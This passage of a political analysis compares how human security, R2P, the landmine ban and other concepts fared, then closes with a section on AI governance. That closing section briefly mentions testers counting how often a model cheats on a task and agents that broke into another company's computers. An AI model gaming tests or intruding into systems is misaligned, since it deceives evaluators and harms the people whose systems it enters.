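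The two treaties have the strongest records, partly because the table treats legally binding duties both as part of a concept's scope and as a sign of success. A fairer comparison leaves out legal duties and covers only money, staff, use and survival. The treaties still do best, and the UN's broad version of human security does better than Canada's narrow one.

### Breadth

Japan and Canada both promoted human security from the late 1990s, and Japan's broad version has lasted longer than Canada's narrower one. Japan's trust fund still makes grants, whereas Canada's foreign ministry gave up the term within about ten years. Roland Paris had warned that a term covering almost every misfortune would be of little use for policy, but in this case the broader definition did not fade sooner.

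A narrow subject did not guarantee success either. Canada, Norway and Switzerland worked on both landmines and small arms as human security issues, within a few years of each other. The landmine work led to a binding treaty, but the small arms work led only to a programme without legal force. The small arms conference's consensus rule and governments' wish to keep their guns probably explain the difference. The September 11 attacks cannot, because the conference ended in July 2001.

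Narrowness did help when a text allowed outsiders to use coercion. In September 2005, world leaders addressed R2P and human security in the same document. They declared themselves prepared to act against the four crimes covered by R2P, but promised only to discuss human security. The forum and the governments were the same for both concepts, but the lobbying differed, since Kofi Annan, Canada and several African governments had pushed hard for R2P.

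A broad subject can also come with legal duties. The 1966 treaty on economic, social and cultural rights covers food, health, work and social security, and binds the states that ratify it. But it requires them to achieve these rights progressively, as far as their resources allow, so it is hard to show that a poor government has broken it. Neither this treaty nor any of the six cases combines a long list of threats with strict deadlines.

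### The cost to governments

Governments seem to accept a broad idea once it demands little of them. The best evidence is the 2012 resolution, which covers many kinds of threat but adds no duties. Newman (2016), in *Human Security: Reconciling Critical Aspirations with Political 'Realities'*, shows how far the idea had moved by then. UNDP's 1994 list of threats to personal security put torture by the state first. The resolution does not acknowledge that a government may be the source of the danger.

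Sovereignty cannot fully explain which concepts lasted, since well over a hundred governments accepted strict duties on landmines and let an international court try their own citizens. These duties burdened some governments much more than others. A country at peace with its neighbours gave up little when it renounced mines, and the five countries that have since left the mine ban treaty did so once they felt threatened.

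This explanation risks being circular, because anyone can say afterwards that the governments that signed had little to lose. It is useful only if what each government stood to lose was known beforehand. For landmines it mostly was, since the largest stockpiles and the most heavily mined borders were known in 1997. The governments that had them largely did not join the treaty.

### Sponsors, instruments and timing

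A sponsor with money made a large difference to the broad version of human security. Nobody paid for the fund that Mahbub ul Haq's team proposed in 1994, but the one Japan started in 1999 on much the same idea is still running. Japan's funding did not create legal duties, however, or attract many other donors.

Money matters less if the concept is attached to a treaty or institution that can run without its sponsor. Lloyd Axworthy left office in 2000, and Keizo Obuchi, who founded Japan's fund, died the same year. The landmine ban, the court and the fund all continued because each had its own rules and either staff or a bank account. The Human Security Network, which Axworthy also helped found, had no secretariat and gradually lost importance.

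After Canada's 2006 election, Stephen Harper's government stopped using the phrase "human security" but stayed in both treaties. This is the clearest comparison because the country, the ministers and the period were the same. The government probably stayed because leaving a treaty is much harder than dropping a phrase.

Human security has also lasted where a government built it into ordinary administration. Thailand has a Ministry of Social Development and Human Security. *Human Security Thinking in Practice* (Gasper and Gómez, 2015) reports that researchers in Benin combined survey answers on UNDP's seven categories into an index, which the national statistical offices agreed to keep producing. Neither example has had much influence abroad, but neither depends on a foreign minister to promote it.

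Timing seems to matter mainly through its effect on sponsors. After September 2001 Axworthy's successors turned to terrorism and the American border, and the wider Canadian agenda suffered. But the court's statute came into force ten months after the attacks, and world leaders agreed on R2P two years after the invasion of Iraq, although the war had made many governments suspicious of the idea. The war helped the EU doctrine. Den Boer and de Wilde (2008) point out in *The Viability of Human Security* that the scandals over American soldiers' conduct in Iraq made a different way of using soldiers look attractive just as the EU was building its own military forces.

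### What scholars have blamed

Mary Martin and Taylor Owen were among the first to ask why human security had faded. In *The second generation of human security* (2010), they blame UN officials for never making the concept's meaning clear, confusing work on human rights with work on human development, and stretching the concept too far. In an extract on Duck of Minerva, they add that the term had almost disappeared from the secretary-general's reports.

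Some evidence suggests that the vagueness put people off. According to E-International Relations, the former UN official Lakhdar Brahimi allegedly told Martin and Owen that he avoided the term because he did not know exactly what he meant by it and worried that somebody would contradict him. An article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options also raised practical concerns about what would become of aid, health and environmental policy if they all counted as security, and warned of "anarchy in the mandates of various government agencies".

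The 2012 resolution partly tested this diagnosis, because it gave the UN its first agreed description of human security. If the lack of one had been the main obstacle, the concept should have recovered. Instead Japan's contributions stayed low, and three years later governments left the term out of the Sustainable Development Goals. Martin and Owen could reply that the resolution was unclear, but governments still use "national security", which is hardly more precise.

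The political scientist David Chandler gave a less charitable explanation in 2008. In Newman's summary, Chandler argues that governments took up human security because it served their existing interests, and that they adopted the language but changed little of what they did. This fits the 2012 resolution well. It also helps to explain why governments could abandon the term so easily, since they would have had few policies to reverse.

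Chandler also made a much stronger claim in *Human security II* (2008), a reply to Owen and other critics. He set out to expose human security as the "dominant framework of international regulation", in which strong states manage weak ones. Newman objects convincingly that powerful states would have embraced human security far more actively if it were a good tool of control. Most of its programmes are also too small to control anyone. They pay for things like school meals, mosquito nets and help for refugees, and aid agencies do the same work elsewhere under other names.

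Newman agrees with part of Chandler's criticism. The UN's projects improve people's lives but do not address the larger causes of their insecurity, such as debt, the terms of trade, arms sales and the price of medicines. Newman still thinks it would be wrong to dismiss them, provided they do not strengthen the people responsible for the harm or divert effort from addressing its causes.

Gasper and Gómez think such verdicts come too early. They compare human security with human rights, which also had a mixed record twenty years after the Universal Declaration of 1948. They accept that many of the changes since 1994 look limited and slow compared with what people need, but argue that some look fairly fast by historical precedent. They also warn against looking for the idea's influence in only one or two places, since it has spread into research on migration, climate change and violence against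 women even as foreign ministries lost interest.

The dates make the comparison with human rights less encouraging. UN members adopted two binding human rights treaties 18 years after the Universal Declaration, but 18 years after UNDP's report they adopted a resolution stating that human security creates no additional legal obligations. Gasper and Gómez could fairly answer that governments wrote the 1948 text, whereas a small UN team wrote the 1994 report, so the count for human security should start later.

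Campaigners made human rights powerful by pointing to duties that governments had accepted and then broken, but a villager whose government ignores the 2012 resolution on human security has no such duty to point to. This difference matters more than human security's later start, and would remain even if both ideas had started at the same time. Human security may keep spreading as a way of studying people's lives, as Gasper has long hoped, without ever gaining the force of human rights.

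### The European Union's doctrine as a test

The EU doctrine was unusual in being broad on threats but specific about forces and rules. It should have failed if breadth ruins a concept, but should have lasted if a concrete plan saves one.

A study group led by Mary Kaldor, a scholar of war at the London School of Economics, presented *A human security doctrine for Europe* (2004) to Javier Solana, then the EU's foreign policy chief, in Barcelona on 15 September 2004. A Council of the European Union (2004) press release summed up the group's proposal as protecting individuals "through law-enforcement with the occasional use of force".

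*Human Security: A European Strategic Narrative* (Kaldor, Martin and Selchow, 2008) covers a wide range of threats, including genocide, slavery, floods, and massive violations of the rights to food, health and housing, as long as they are "intolerable". This is a threshold definition, much like the one from the Commission on Human Security.

The plan for dealing with these threats was far more specific than anything in the UN's texts. Den Boer and de Wilde describe a force of 15,000 people, at least a third of them civilians, such as police officers, human rights monitors and aid specialists. Its seven principles included putting human rights first, acting under clear political authority, consulting local people and using only appropriate force. Soldiers would act much like police, giving priority to protecting civilians over defeating an enemy. Kaldor, Martin and Selchow later suggested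 printing a version of the principles on a card for staff to carry in the field.

The EU never created the force. Its troops would have had to come from member states, which decide for themselves where their soldiers go. But the European Union (2008) did adopt the phrase, stating in a report on its security strategy that it had "worked to build human security" by reducing poverty, promoting good governance and human rights, and assisting development. The EU was already doing all of this, so the report supports Chandler's view that governments adopt the language when doing so requires nothing new of them.

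Kaldor's Human Security Study Group, which she convened with Solana after he left office, continued to promote the concept. Its report *From Hybrid Peace to Human Security* (2016) presented Solana's second successor, Federica Mogherini, with a new version of human security as an alternative to geopolitics and the war on terror. The EU's global strategy of that year took up some of the report's ideas. But according to *A farewell to human security in EU policy thinking?* (Bargués 2025), the term had disappeared from the main documents by 2025. That year's white paper on defence concentrates on deterrence and rearmament.

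Bargués gives two reasons why the EU's approach faded. First, it had grown too broad, more in its methods than in its list of threats. EU officials tried to work with every kind of partner, from the UN to village groups, using every kind of instrument at every stage of a conflict, so the work never seemed finished and its success was hard to show. Second, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, rivalry between the great powers and doubts about American protection turned European leaders back to military defence.

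The return of power politics explains the timing of human security's decline better than the concept's breadth does. The EU's methods had been broad for more than a decade while human security was still in favour, and the decisive change came after the invasion. Breadth may explain why the concept had so few defenders by then, since officials who wanted to save it could point to no force, budget or clear list of achievements. The detail in the 2004 proposal did not help, because the proposal itself created no jobs or legal duties.

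The same war put pressure on the landmine ban. Five EU members left the treaty after giving formal notice, and the other 22 are still in it. Human security, by contrast, disappeared from EU strategy without a vote or a notice period. NATO has adopted the term and set up a human security unit in 2019. It uses the term for a short list of military concerns, including the protection of civilians, human trafficking and sexual violence in war.

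### How much six cases can show

Six cases are very few, and they are not independent. Canada was a leading sponsor of four, and some people worked on more than one, such as Sadako Ogata, who worked on both human security and R2P. All six took shape between 1994 and 2005, when the United States had no serious rival and Russia and China were more willing to compromise. The comparison also leaves out most of the proposals that failed immediately, such as Haq's Economic Security Council. Including more of them would give further evidence that a concrete plan does not guarantee success.

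Governments also choose definitions for reasons of their own. Gasper and Gómez trace Canada's narrow definition of human security to 1999, after the success of the two treaties and in response to severe budget cuts. Ministers wanted targets they could reach with little money, and people around Axworthy saw a focus on violence as a first stage toward a wider agenda. Canada was already acting and narrowed the concept so that it could continue. Pakistan's ambassador, by contrast, proposed the list of crimes for R2P to limit what other states could do in the doctrine's name.

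Counting both decisions as evidence about narrow definitions would mix opposite motives. It is also possible that governments' willingness to act explains most of the record. When enough governments wanted to act, they wrote a precise text with duties, and otherwise they wrote a vague one or a precise one that protected them. If willingness is the explanation, the definition reflects what governments had already decided and does little to change it.

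A concept's definition probably has some effect of its own, at least on arguments. The responsibility to protect covers four listed crimes, and that list shaped the dispute over the 2008 cyclone in Myanmar, though probably not its outcome. The evidence that legal form matters is better, because Harper's government kept the treaties while dropping the phrase "human security". But it may have kept them simply because they required little of Canada.

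### Where AI is different

The older concepts mostly concerned what governments do to people or fail to do for them. Armies lay mines, and officials and soldiers commit many of the crimes that R2P covers, so governments were often writing rules for their own conduct. The most advanced AI models come largely from companies, which governments routinely restrict. When the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, it needed neither a UN vote nor another country's consent.

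This makes sovereignty less of an obstacle inside the countries where the companies are based, but it may be as large an obstacle as ever for other countries. A government may defend its leading AI company against foreign rules much as it would defend its borders, as the American testing centre's mandate already implies. Governments also buy AI for their armed forces and intelligence agencies.

Some AI risks are also much easier to measure than human insecurity. Researchers never agreed on how much deprivation should count as a threat to the vital core of life. A testing team can give a model the same task a thousand times and count how often it cheats, and other teams can repeat the test. Members of the landmine ban can similarly count destroyed mines.

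Test results are less conclusive than they seem, even apart from the problems of method that the institutes' joint tests exposed. Testers can report that a model raises novices' scores by a fifth, but not whether that is too much. Some harms, such as biased hiring, are also easier to test for than others, such as job losses, so an institute that prefers clear results could end up with a narrow agenda that nobody chose.

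The largest difference may be how quickly the definitions go out of date. The landmine treaty defines a mine by what sets it off, and that definition works as well now as it did in 1997. Definitions of dangerous AI age much faster. At Bletchley in 2023, governments described frontier models as those at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. If that means the date of signing, the term now covers models that anyone can download. If the standard moves with the technology, a model drops out of the category as soon as better ones appear, although it is no less dangerous.

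UN members took seven years to agree on a text about human security. The first AI safety institute is only three years old, and in that time the systems it tests have gone from chatbots to agents that have broken into another company's computers.
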